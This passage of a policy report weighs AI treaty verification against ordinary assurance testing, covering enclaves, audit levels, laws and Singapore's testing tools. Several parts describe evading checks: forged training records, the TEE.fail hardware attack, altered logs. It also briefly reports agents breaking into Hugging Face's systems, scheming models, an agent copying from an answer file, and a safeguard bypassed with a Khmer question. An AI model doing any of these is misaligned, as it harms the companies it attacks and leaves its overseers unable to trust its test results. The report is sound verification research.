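Most proposals for checking the training claim go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his scheme, software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep records of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model, so that it could explain any snapshot. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips, read the snapshots and ask for the matching records. The scheme also includes monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips without these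 features.

Inspectors test the records by re-running a random sample of segments of the training run, each leading from one recorded version of the model to the next. If a run of 10^27 operations is divided into 100,000 equal segments and 1% of them have false records, re-running 300 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

That would still take 3 × 10^24 operations, or about 87 days on 1,000 of the chips described in Case B. Shorter segments would need less computing, but the developer would have to store more versions of the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so 100,000 versions would fill 200 petabytes, and the extra information needed to resume training would take up more space.

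As with lists of declared work, random checks are poor at finding a single false entry. A state could train a model in secret and then claim it came from a smaller run that includes one false segment, in which the weights jump from an early version to the finished model. Three hundred random checks would have a 0.3% chance of hitting that segment, so inspectors should also check the segments in which the weights change most. The state could then spread the jump over thousands of segments, but random checks would probably find some of them.

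A state might pass these checks with a better forgery, constructing data and code so that each segment gives the recorded result when inspectors repeat it, even though the real training happened differently. Baker and colleagues list detecting such data and code as an unsolved research problem. Rounding makes detection harder, because repeating a segment on other chips gives a close but not identical result. Inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheating state can hide small changes within that allowance.

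Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud made some progress in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which introduced the term "proof of training data". One of their methods requires the developer to commit in advance to the source of the training run's random choices, so that it can't pick convenient ones afterwards. Another relies on models temporarily doing better on data they have just seen. If certain documents are recorded as just used in training, but the model predicts them no better than documents it has yet to see, the record is probably false.

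Their procedures caught every attack then in the research literature on such proofs, but a government that wanted to cheat would read the same papers and design a new one.

Inspectors also need somewhere to repeat the segments. The state won't put its model and data on a rival's computers, and the rival has no reason to trust results from the state's computers. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that all parties trust, though they call this "a tall order".

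### Instruments that both sides must trust

Nuclear arms controllers have long worked on the same problem. Inspectors who want to confirm that a sealed container holds part of a warhead can't look inside, because they would learn how to build one. They have to use an instrument to check the contents, and they must know that its results are accurate while the host must know that it doesn't leak secrets.

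These demands conflict. An instrument the inspectors bring might contain a hidden recorder, while one the host supplies might show a green light whatever is in the container. The inspectors could take the host's instrument apart after the measurement to check that it was genuine, but by then it may hold the host's secrets.

An information barrier is a device, with procedures for using it, that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only whether the object meets an agreed criterion. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the first field test, held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles for the exercise. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs of one type, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania", who followed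 one bomb through the process. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

The barrier measured the gamma rays coming from a sealed container and compared them with those expected from the declared material. A green light meant that the material was present, and a red light meant that it was absent or that there was too little of it. The barrier showed nothing else and deleted its data immediately after each result.

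The two countries agreed on the design, and each built a prototype from ordinary electronic parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could then examine the one removed. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

To see why swapping parts helps, suppose the host supplies ten modules that should be identical. The inspectors pick one at random to put in the device and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one module, there is a one in ten chance that it ends up in the device and goes undetected. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspectors are sure to find at least one. Taking the nine modules apart doesn't expose the host's secrets, because those modules never touched any sensitive data.

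In the exercise, the barrier gave a green light all four times, and both teams said they were highly confident that they had met their obligations. But some of the inspectors' seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times inspectors outnumbered hosts, so some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The teams also only pretended to authenticate the inspection equipment, although they called authentication a vital part of any real system.

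No measurement in the exercise could confirm that the object was a bomb of the declared type. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem." The barrier can show that a container holds the right kind of material, but not that the material came from a real weapon.

The next exercise, in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors. It took place at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norway inspecting, and the hosts had orders to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the hosts withheld the building plans and details of how the containers were built. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and they failed to produce a suitable inspection strategy.

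By 2012 the barrier could measure real plutonium, and the team tested it at a nuclear site in Scotland. It checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed level, without revealing the ratio. The team also wrote the software in two programming languages to learn which version would be easier for the parties to authenticate. After eight years, the two governments still described the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field.

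The same paper distinguishes trust from confidence. Two states may distrust each other and still be confident that they would notice cheating, which is what a treaty needs. The paper also warns that inspectors can mistake their growing trust in a friendly host for confidence in the process. This may have happened in 2009, when the teams grew friendlier as they worked and the inspectors called the hosts' cooperation exemplary.

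### A cluster that answers only "pass" or "fail"

Inspectors could apply the same idea to AI with a computing cluster that both parties secure and that releases only a single word. For the test in Case B, it might work like this:

1. The state publishes a hash of its model when it declares it.
2. The parties agree on the cluster's software and choose its chips at random from a larger batch.
3. Both guard the building, and each checks the cluster before use.
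4. The state sends in its encrypted model. The cluster takes the hash and stops if it differs from the published one.
5. The inspectors send in their encrypted questions. The cluster runs the test, reports "pass" or "fail" and erases everything.

This would solve two problems with testing on the state's own machines. The state would never see the questions, so the inspectors could reuse them. The inspectors could also fine-tune the model on a dangerous example without the state's staff seeing the example.

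The cluster could re-run segments of training in the same way and report only whether the results matched. The state would have to send in the training data and intermediate versions of the model as well, so more of its secrets would depend on the building's security.

AI inspectors would have one big advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a cluster can compare a model file with the declared one bit by bit, while no one can take the hash of a warhead. They would still face the initialization problem, in the form of the state's claim that the declared model is the one it deploys. The cluster can confirm that it tested the declared file, but it can't verify what the state runs elsewhere.

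Even yes-or-no test results reveal some information about a model. Twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities, so inspectors allowed to choose each test after seeing the last result could slowly learn about the model's design. The treaty would have to limit the number of tests and fix their content in advance.

Disputes over a bare "fail" would also be hard to settle. If the state claimed that its model had merely cheated, neither side could read the transcript to check. Instead of erasing everything, as the nuclear barrier did, the cluster could keep an encrypted transcript that opens only with a key from each party. But the secrets would then be stored for as long as the transcript was.

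The hardware is the greatest difficulty. The British and Norwegian teams could examine a box of ordinary electronics, but a single Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors. Random selection can catch a host who rigs a few chips after delivery, but it can't detect a flaw that the manufacturer put in all of them. According to Baker and colleagues, scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design is an open problem, and small clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built.

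### Tests in secure hardware so far

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried the basic procedure. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they used an Nvidia H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud and managed the exchange with OpenMined's PySyft software. They used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret questions.

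Each organisation first uploaded an imitation of its asset, with the same format but invented content. A researcher used the imitations to write the test code. Both organisations then read and approved the code. The real assets went to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the researcher received the results.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve and run a joint test without handing their assets to each other. It didn't show that the arrangement could protect real secrets, because the model and the questions were public and the researcher could see the model's architecture. OpenMined acknowledges this limitation in *PySyft used for first double-blind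 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Tests involving real secrets followed two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) reports that outside testers examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used AILuminate safety benchmark questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with private prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

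The AVERI test used a single H100. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle was again the human work of legal agreements and code review. They also report technical gaps. Google didn't rewrite all of its secret code in the form their method requires, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything, but it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get an identical file. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

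In treaty terms, the party being checked supplied the building, the model, some unseen code and the confirmation that the instrument was genuine. This was reasonable for a pilot meant to keep test questions from leaking into later training, but a rival government could not accept it. Trask and colleagues also don't report comparing the weights in the enclave with those that serve Google's customers, so the pilot left the deployment claim untested.

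Inspectors looking for hidden abilities would also want to see inside the model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of this by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so they have an interest in its success. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips and recorded the model's internal activity. Encryption slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use.

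Most of the extra delay comes from additional messages between the graphics chip and the main processor, each of which the secure hardware encrypts. The graphics chip normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each word it generates, but the inspection tool has to interrupt this to copy out the model's activity, which requires many more messages. A test that takes 100 hours would take up to 138, which a treaty inspectorate could tolerate.

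### How secure hardware fails

All of these trials assume that no one can extract the secrets inside the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that breaks this assumption. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, built from parts costing less than $1,000, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that approved software is running in an enclave. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

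Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will resist physical tampering. That is a fair answer for a bank that rents servers from a reputable company, but a state in Case B has its own data centres, with as much time as it likes and far more than $1,000 to spend on tampering.

Software around the chip can fail as well. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a system in which Meta uses enclaves to process users' encrypted messages. Before launch, the firm found several flaws that compromised the system's privacy. Some flaws of this kind arise when the attestation leaves out one of the enclave's inputs, so that someone can change that input without changing the hash. Meta had asked for the review because it wanted to find the flaws, and it has fixed them, but a state that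 found such a flaw in a treaty system might keep it for later use.

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state, and the 2025 attack supports their warning. The attack weakens the deployment claim much more than the test claim. A jointly guarded cluster might have 1,000 chips in one building, and a state that wanted to attach a device to one of them would have to get it past the other side's guards and cameras. The machines that serve the public could number in the hundreds of thousands, in halls where only the state's own staff work. An attestation from those halls is little more reliable than the state's word until chips can withstand tampering by their owners or inspectors can guard the halls too.

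## Cases that fall between assurance and treaty verification

A sceptic could still argue that assurance testing and treaty verification differ only in degree. The bank's testers in Case A would look a lot like the inspectors in Case B if they had a year instead of three weeks, access to the model's weights and the bank's computing records, and permission to arrive unannounced. If the sceptic is right, a country that does assurance testing well could progress to the harder task of treaty verification by adding time, money and access.

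The literature partly supports the sceptic. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a five-step scale of access to AI systems, from observing a system's behaviour to "state-embedded" access. Brundage and colleagues put company audits and arms control on a single scale of confidence, the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

### The four AI Assurance Levels

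An AAL indicates how much readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer, a company whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
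| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, compute records, sample logs, staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights and training data of all models; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to buildings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

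Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon.

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, do some red teaming and read what the company gives them. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would notice an ability that standard tests reveal, or a safeguard that plainly fails. But they largely trust the company's statements, so they would miss a written policy that the company doesn't follow and anything the company hid.

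An AAL-2 audit relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging, compare the statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, and ask staff how decisions are really made. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its own release rules for a particular launch. The audit exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it would probably miss a secret training run because the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

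AAL-3 auditors can examine anything in the company and follow major training runs as they happen. They also account for the company's compute. One sample conclusion is that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", which is very close to what the parties to Case B want to know. The auditors could still miss deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or the chip supply chain, or involves several parties working together.

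AAL-4 is for that kind of opponent. Several teams work independently, inspect sites without warning, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and attack their own verification equipment. They also offer bounties to anyone who reveals hidden computing. Even after accounting for possible evasion, they could conclude that a company had kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues expect this level to miss only evasion methods that well-funded designers had not thought of and unknown flaws in long-studied cryptography.

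### How an accurate audit can mislead

Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues want this because auditors can be right about what they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four kinds.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. The bank's customer assistant could pass every test while a second, staff-only assistant has no filter and can access every account. *Configuration drift* means the system has changed since the audit, or the audited settings never matched the ones in use.

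A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help a user who spreads the request over several, or who connects the model to software that acts on its answers. The fourth error is a *boundary mismatch* in security, where a company protects its public service well but its model weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested.

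The proposed remedy of auditing the whole company still covers too little to verify a treaty. Suppose a state in Case B has five frontier developers that all pass an AAL-4 audit, while its defence ministry trains a model at a site that belongs to none of them. The state has broken the treaty even though all five audit reports are accurate.

### What "treaty-grade" means

Brundage and colleagues say AAL-4 would give "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks, meaning that people could rely on the findings even if the company took every opportunity to cut corners and deceive. They borrowed the idea from arms control because existing auditing standards have no well-defined category of "very high assurance". They think such audits may one day be needed to verify American and Chinese cooperation on basic AI safety standards, or for domestic regulation if the risks become serious enough.

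The label therefore describes how much dishonesty by the company the audit is meant to withstand. It doesn't mean that a treaty exists or that a foreign government has agreed to accept the result.

Late 2027 looks too early for AAL-4. The Oxford report on verification estimated in 2025 that checking rules on data-centre computing would take five years of serious effort. Ben Harack and Robert Trager co-wrote both papers, although the newer one says not all its authors endorse every claim. Some parts of AAL-4 are ready sooner than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

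The cost estimate also looks low if it is meant to include equipment. Five million dollars a year would pay for 20 specialists at an assumed $250,000 each. If precise monitoring needs one device per chip, equipping a million chips at an assumed $100 per device would cost $100 million.

In January, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute isn't exactly trying to be the auditor, but plans pilots to get auditing started.

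The test of a Gemini model in a secure enclave in August was one such case. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. Every level above AAL-1 will need similar ways to protect secrets. But the pilot was a narrow audit because it did not examine the company's practices.

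*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of the higher levels the broadest in the literature its authors know of, but finds that nobody has proposed auditing how well a company's staff understand their work. This gap could weaken interviews in particular, because an engineer can't reveal a violation by an automated research system if she doesn't understand what the system did.

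MINT Research reports that Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models. Apollo argues that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, may appear partway through training and then disappear from view, so auditors who tested only the final version would miss them. Apollo proposes giving outsiders intermediate versions of the model first, then training data, and finally records of how the developer responded to warning signs. AAL-3 already allows for much of this in principle, so Apollo's proposal is mainly a reason to do it sooner.

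### Where a Singapore-style test belongs

The AAL scale does not cover the bank's test because Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that, like the bank, only deploy models built by others. Even a perfect test of the bank's assistant would not count as a low-grade audit of the company that trained the underlying model.

AAL-1 is the nearest match if only the methods count. In both cases, testers mostly send messages to a system for a few weeks and trust its owner about the rest. But AAL-1 involves far more work. Many projects in Singapore's 2025 pilot took 50 to 100 hours, or $10,000–20,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, while AAL-1 costs at least $300,000. Much of the extra effort goes into testing for dangerous abilities with some safeguards switched off, and into questions about the company's decisions.

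The two kinds of check can support each other. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the frontier model it builds on has also been audited. A bank that uses a supplier's model, for example, can test whether its own filter stops leaks, but it has no practical way to find out whether the model was trained to hide something.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from audit in a way that fits Singapore's tools better than the AALs do. It uses "assurance" for checks that are meant to improve a system and may be voluntary, and "audit" for retrospective checks that look for fault and respond to a legal requirement. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried their assurance method on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a housing tool at a public agency, and found problems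 specific to each. Much of the method consists of interviewing the people who build and use the system, so it depends on the owner wanting to hear about problems.

Seth and Sankarapu reach a similar conclusion about AI Verify. Of their seven main cases, it is the only one they rate as even partly open to routine verification by outsiders, because many of its claims concern properties such as bias and robustness, which show up in behaviour. They don't think it can establish that a model has no hidden objectives.

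### Conformity assessment in the EU

Lawmakers may make a voluntary test compulsory without treating the company with much more suspicion. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, for example, the provider of a loan-scoring model will have to show that the model meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, a process called conformity assessment. For many kinds of system, including loan scoring, the provider may do the assessment itself, so the law will require a first-party check.

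Seth and Sankarapu point out that a company can satisfy the letter of a law with documents and its own statements, even though outsiders can't confirm the underlying claim. For instance, the Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be and provides no method for checking it.

The Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models come closer to Case B. Developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundredth of Case B's threshold, and must test them for serious risks. According to MINT Research, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for such models must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

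These rules also apply to American and Chinese developers that want European customers. European regulators can demand answers from them because they control access to the market, as American regulators could from Volkswagen. The Act doesn't cover a model that its developer keeps out of Europe and uses only at home, or AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the defence ministry's secret run would not breach it.

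### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty whose parties promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. A state might break it by letting an agency use a biased program to deny people benefits, with no way to appeal. The other parties would learn about this mainly from reports, complaints and court cases. They have no right to send inspectors to test the program or count the agency's chips.

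DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024) notes that the convention relies mainly on monitoring and seems to lack specific penalties such as fines. The convention also excludes national defence, where a state would be most likely to hide a large training run.

The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and was still the only party in September. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. The Council of Europe's June list of signatories included the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China or Singapore.

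Assurance tools fit this treaty quite well. A government could use a fairness test to support its report on the benefits program, and the other parties could ask to see the results. Whether a check counts as treaty verification of the Case B kind therefore depends on what the treaty forbids and who may look for breaches, not on the word "treaty" in its title.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the EU in making developers accept outside auditors. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that 100,000 Case B chips would reach in about 29 days. From 2028, developers of these models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according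 to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

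The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include writing a plan for catastrophic risks and following it. The Act lists the subjects the plan must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer, so a company with a weak plan can pass by following it. The Act doesn't name an assurance level, and audits could fall anywhere from AAL-1 to AAL-2 depending on how auditors read "reasonably necessary".

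Critics of the Illinois AI bill worried about the auditors. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, thought an early version would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Later amendments added rules on who may audit. The trade group TechNet still objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

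Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the simple deterrence model described earlier, a developer that hoped to gain $10 million from a first violation would need to face a 91% chance of being caught to be deterred. That figure assumes that the developer loses the gain if caught, which a fine alone doesn't ensure. Damage to its reputation may well be a greater threat than the fine.

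The Act would be of little use to a rival state. It covers only non-governmental organisations, so a government laboratory could train any model. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may first remove anything that would harm its trade secrets or American national security. China would therefore be reading a report by an auditor that an American company chose, and the passages most relevant to China might be missing.

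A federal law alone would not change this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". Even if Congress passed it and required strict audits, the United States would still be checking its own companies.

### Which differences more auditing would remove

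A difference is one of degree if more of the same work would remove it. The differences in time, access and cost are of this kind. An auditor with three months usually learns more than one with three weeks, and one who can also see the weights learns still more. The sceptic is at least right that assurance work can grow into something close to inspection of a declared facility, as the progression from AAL-1 to AAL-3 shows.

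Undeclared activity is a harder test for the sceptic, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 do cover it inside one company. Auditors can account for the company's known chips and offer rewards for information about any others. But they start with a named company that has offices, accounts and employees to question. No client would hire an auditor for the defence ministry's secret site, and the site appears in no company's records. Further audits of the five developers would not find it unless one of them was involved. Inspectors would have to search the rest of the country, for instance by tracking chips from the factory.

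Giving auditors more time does not give them a right to inspect either. MINT Research describes an outside review, published in August 2026, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' messages to one another. They did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

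Legal rights vary in extent, as the American and Soviet dispute over the number of inspections shows. The Illinois auditor has greater rights than the bank's testers, and the European Commission has greater rights still. But American and European laws give those rights to American and European bodies. The other parties to Case B can have them only if the state agrees to be inspected by someone outside its control.

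The other parties must also believe the Verifier. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the auditors of American developers would cover up a breach if Washington asked them to. If honest auditors catch 95% of breaches, Beijing can expect to learn of roughly 67% of breaches (0.7 × 0.95). Catching 99% would raise this only to 69%, and no improvement in method could raise it above 70%. A team that Beijing helped to choose could exceed 70%, even if its technical skills were slightly worse.

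Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, and they hope independent auditors can act as trusted intermediaries. At AAL-4, however, they expect that governments will probably have to be involved and that audit teams may need members from several jurisdictions. An auditing firm can train its own staff to that standard but can't appoint another country's inspectors.

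## Which testing tools could serve treaty verification

Inspectors whom both sides accept would still need tests, and software to run them. Singapore's tools are free, public and already in use, so the parties to Case B might hope to save some work by adapting them. For each tool, they would have to ask:

- Which subgoal does it serve: 1.A (accurate declarations), 1.B (compliant uses), 2.A (no undeclared work at known facilities) or 2.B (no hidden facilities)?
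- Does its result survive a state that knows the tool and wants to defeat it?
- Could both sides trust it to run without leaking their secrets?

No tool serves 2.A or 2.B, because each one starts from a system that somebody has supplied.

| Tool | Subgoal | Survives a cheat who knows it? | Safe with both sides' secrets? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's test-running software | 1.B | Not on the state's own machines | Yes, in a jointly secured cluster | Usable after moving it there and signing the results |
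| Moonshot's connectors | 1.A, 1.B | No, if the state controls what answers | Only with a local model | Usable after a rewrite for the test; usable as they are for sampling a public service |
| Published prompts | 1.B | No | Yes, they contain no secrets | Not usable for the treaty's test; usable as they are for rehearsals |
| Red-teaming methods | 1.B | Partly | Only with automated attackers | Usable after adding unpublished attacks and moving the attacker into the cluster |
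| Checks of agent logs | 1.B | No, if the state writes the log | Yes, in the cluster | Usable after the inspectors' software takes over the logging |
| Process checklists | None | No | Mostly | Not usable |
| Summary reports | None | No | Depends on the contents | Not usable |
| Common testing standards | 1.B | Yes | Yes | Usable after adding rules for drawing out hidden abilities |

### The test-running software

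Moonshot sends questions to a model, records and scores the replies, and runs wherever its user chooses. AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, the software's download page, explains how to install it on a personal computer and open it in a browser on the same machine. The newer version that IMDA describes comes as a Docker image, a package containing the program and what it needs to run. A company can add this image to the automated checks on each new release of its application. An AI Verify Foundation leaflet (2024) advertises local control over both testing and the sharing of reports.

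Local control of testing suits a bank, but it would make a treaty test unreliable. The AI Verify Foundation's instructions let the user choose how many prompts to run. Suppose a system gives a bad answer to 5% of prompts. A run of ten prompts has a 60% chance of finding no bad answers. If the user does three such runs and keeps the best, the chance of at least one clean report is 94%. A reader who saw only that report couldn't know about the other two runs.

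The results are also easy to alter. According to *moonshot-data*, AI Verify Foundation's guide to its test material, Moonshot writes them to ordinary data files that hold the prompts, the replies and the time each reply took. Neither that guide nor IMDA's introduction to the newer version mentions a digital signature. Without one, a state could open the file and change a grade from E to A. Engineers could easily add signing, but a state that holds the signing key could still alter the results before signing them.

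These faults come from where the software runs and who controls it, so the parties could keep most of the software and run it on a jointly secured cluster.

Moonshot's connectors, the pieces of code that link it to particular models, need more work. Moonshot includes connectors for commercial providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and users can write others for their own systems. All of them send a question to an address and accept whatever comes back, so a state could put a weaker model at that address. Inspectors would need a connector that sends questions only to a model in the cluster whose file hash they had checked.

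AI Verify's older software is better designed in this one respect because it takes the model file itself, so inspectors could hash the file they were testing. But according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, it only supports models that process tabular data or images. Its tests of fairness, explainability and robustness are also irrelevant to Case B's rule.

### Published prompts

A state can prepare for any test set that it can download, so inspectors would learn very little from a good score on Moonshot's 17,487 general-knowledge questions or 251 prompt-injection attacks. Both sides could still use the sets to rehearse, by running a published set on a publicly available model at home, repeating it in the jointly secured cluster and comparing the results. A large difference would point to a faulty chip, a wrong setting or an altered copy of the software, and neither side would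 have to reveal a secret to run the comparison.

Moonshot users can write their own sets, in a simple file of questions and correct answers, instead of using the published ones. Some developers already restrict access to their benchmarks. IMDA lists one from the security company Lakera that is available only on request, and another for which the benchmark developer MLCommons has published early results without releasing the questions.

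Test questions are much easier to keep secret from the public than from the party being tested. Moonshot, for example, saves every prompt on the machine where it runs, and that machine usually belongs to the application's owner.

Outside companies may also see the test questions and the model's answers. The AI Verify Foundation uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers in its privacy test, and a model hosted by the company Together AI to judge them in many of its tests for harmful content. A treaty test run this way would send an American company questions about biological weapons and a secret model's answers.

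### Red teaming

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. Participants solved a challenge by obtaining a hidden "flag". Flags would be useful to treaty inspectors because each attempt gets a yes-or-no result without a judge having to decide whether it worked. If Case B also covered cyberattacks, testers could hide a flag in a simulated computer network and check whether the model reached it.

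China took part through the research organisation Concordia AI. People from states that distrust one another can evidently attack the same systems under the same rules, although no real secrets were at risk.

A short test may be unreliable, because in the early findings the same prompt sometimes failed and sometimes extracted the data. In one comparison, a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract data from an application in English, while one simple question in Khmer worked at once. IMDA gives this as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur, but a treaty test held only in English and Chinese could miss safeguard failures in other languages.

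Moonshot can also generate attacks automatically. Its attack methods are public, and a state could train its model to resist them, so inspectors would need methods the state hadn't seen. Human attackers adapt better, but they have to read the model's replies, and they would leave the site knowing what they had read. Baker and colleagues suggest physically isolating human auditors, or using AI auditors and wiping their memory afterwards. Moonshot's automated attackers are a simple version of these AI auditors. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for a full audit.

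Red teaming would have a supporting role in the Case B test. The treaty's rule concerns what a model can do, and a successful attack would mainly help testers find that out by getting past the model's refusals.

### Checks of agent logs

The log of an agent test can reveal cheating, such as a model copying its experiment plan from an answer file the testers had left on the system. If nobody may read the log, the parties would have to agree before the test on an automatic check for this kind of cheating.

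Log checks are much weaker when the state keeps the log, because it could delete entries that show prohibited work. As a partial remedy, each entry could include the hash of the previous one, and inspectors could receive the latest hash every hour. Deleting or changing an old entry would then break the chain of hashes. The state could still fail to record an action, so inspectors could use logs from ordinary service as leads but not as proof.

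Even friendly governments are still working out how to test AI agents. UK AISI describes an exercise in which an international network of government AI institutes worked towards common practices for testing them, after two earlier joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025.

### Checklists and summary reports

A process checklist shows that a company can produce documents about its practices. The state in Case B could produce perfect documents for a model that fails the treaty's test. The AI Verify checklist might help a government supervise its own companies, but it can't confirm any of the four subgoals.

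Summary reports have a worse problem, because the AI Verify Foundation lets users design the report first and then run only the tests that report needs. A company that expects to do badly on robustness can leave out the robustness chart. Moonshot's letter grades are also too coarse for a treaty. In one of its sample tests, scores of 0 to 19 all earn an A, so a reader can't tell a model that never fails from one that fails almost a fifth of the time.

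A treaty result should be a short signed statement whose contents the parties fixed in advance. Neither tool's report comes close to this.

### Common testing standards

A testing standard gives two laboratories the same instructions for asking an AI system questions, repeating them and scoring the answers. The standard contains no secrets, so a party trying to cheat gains little by reading it.

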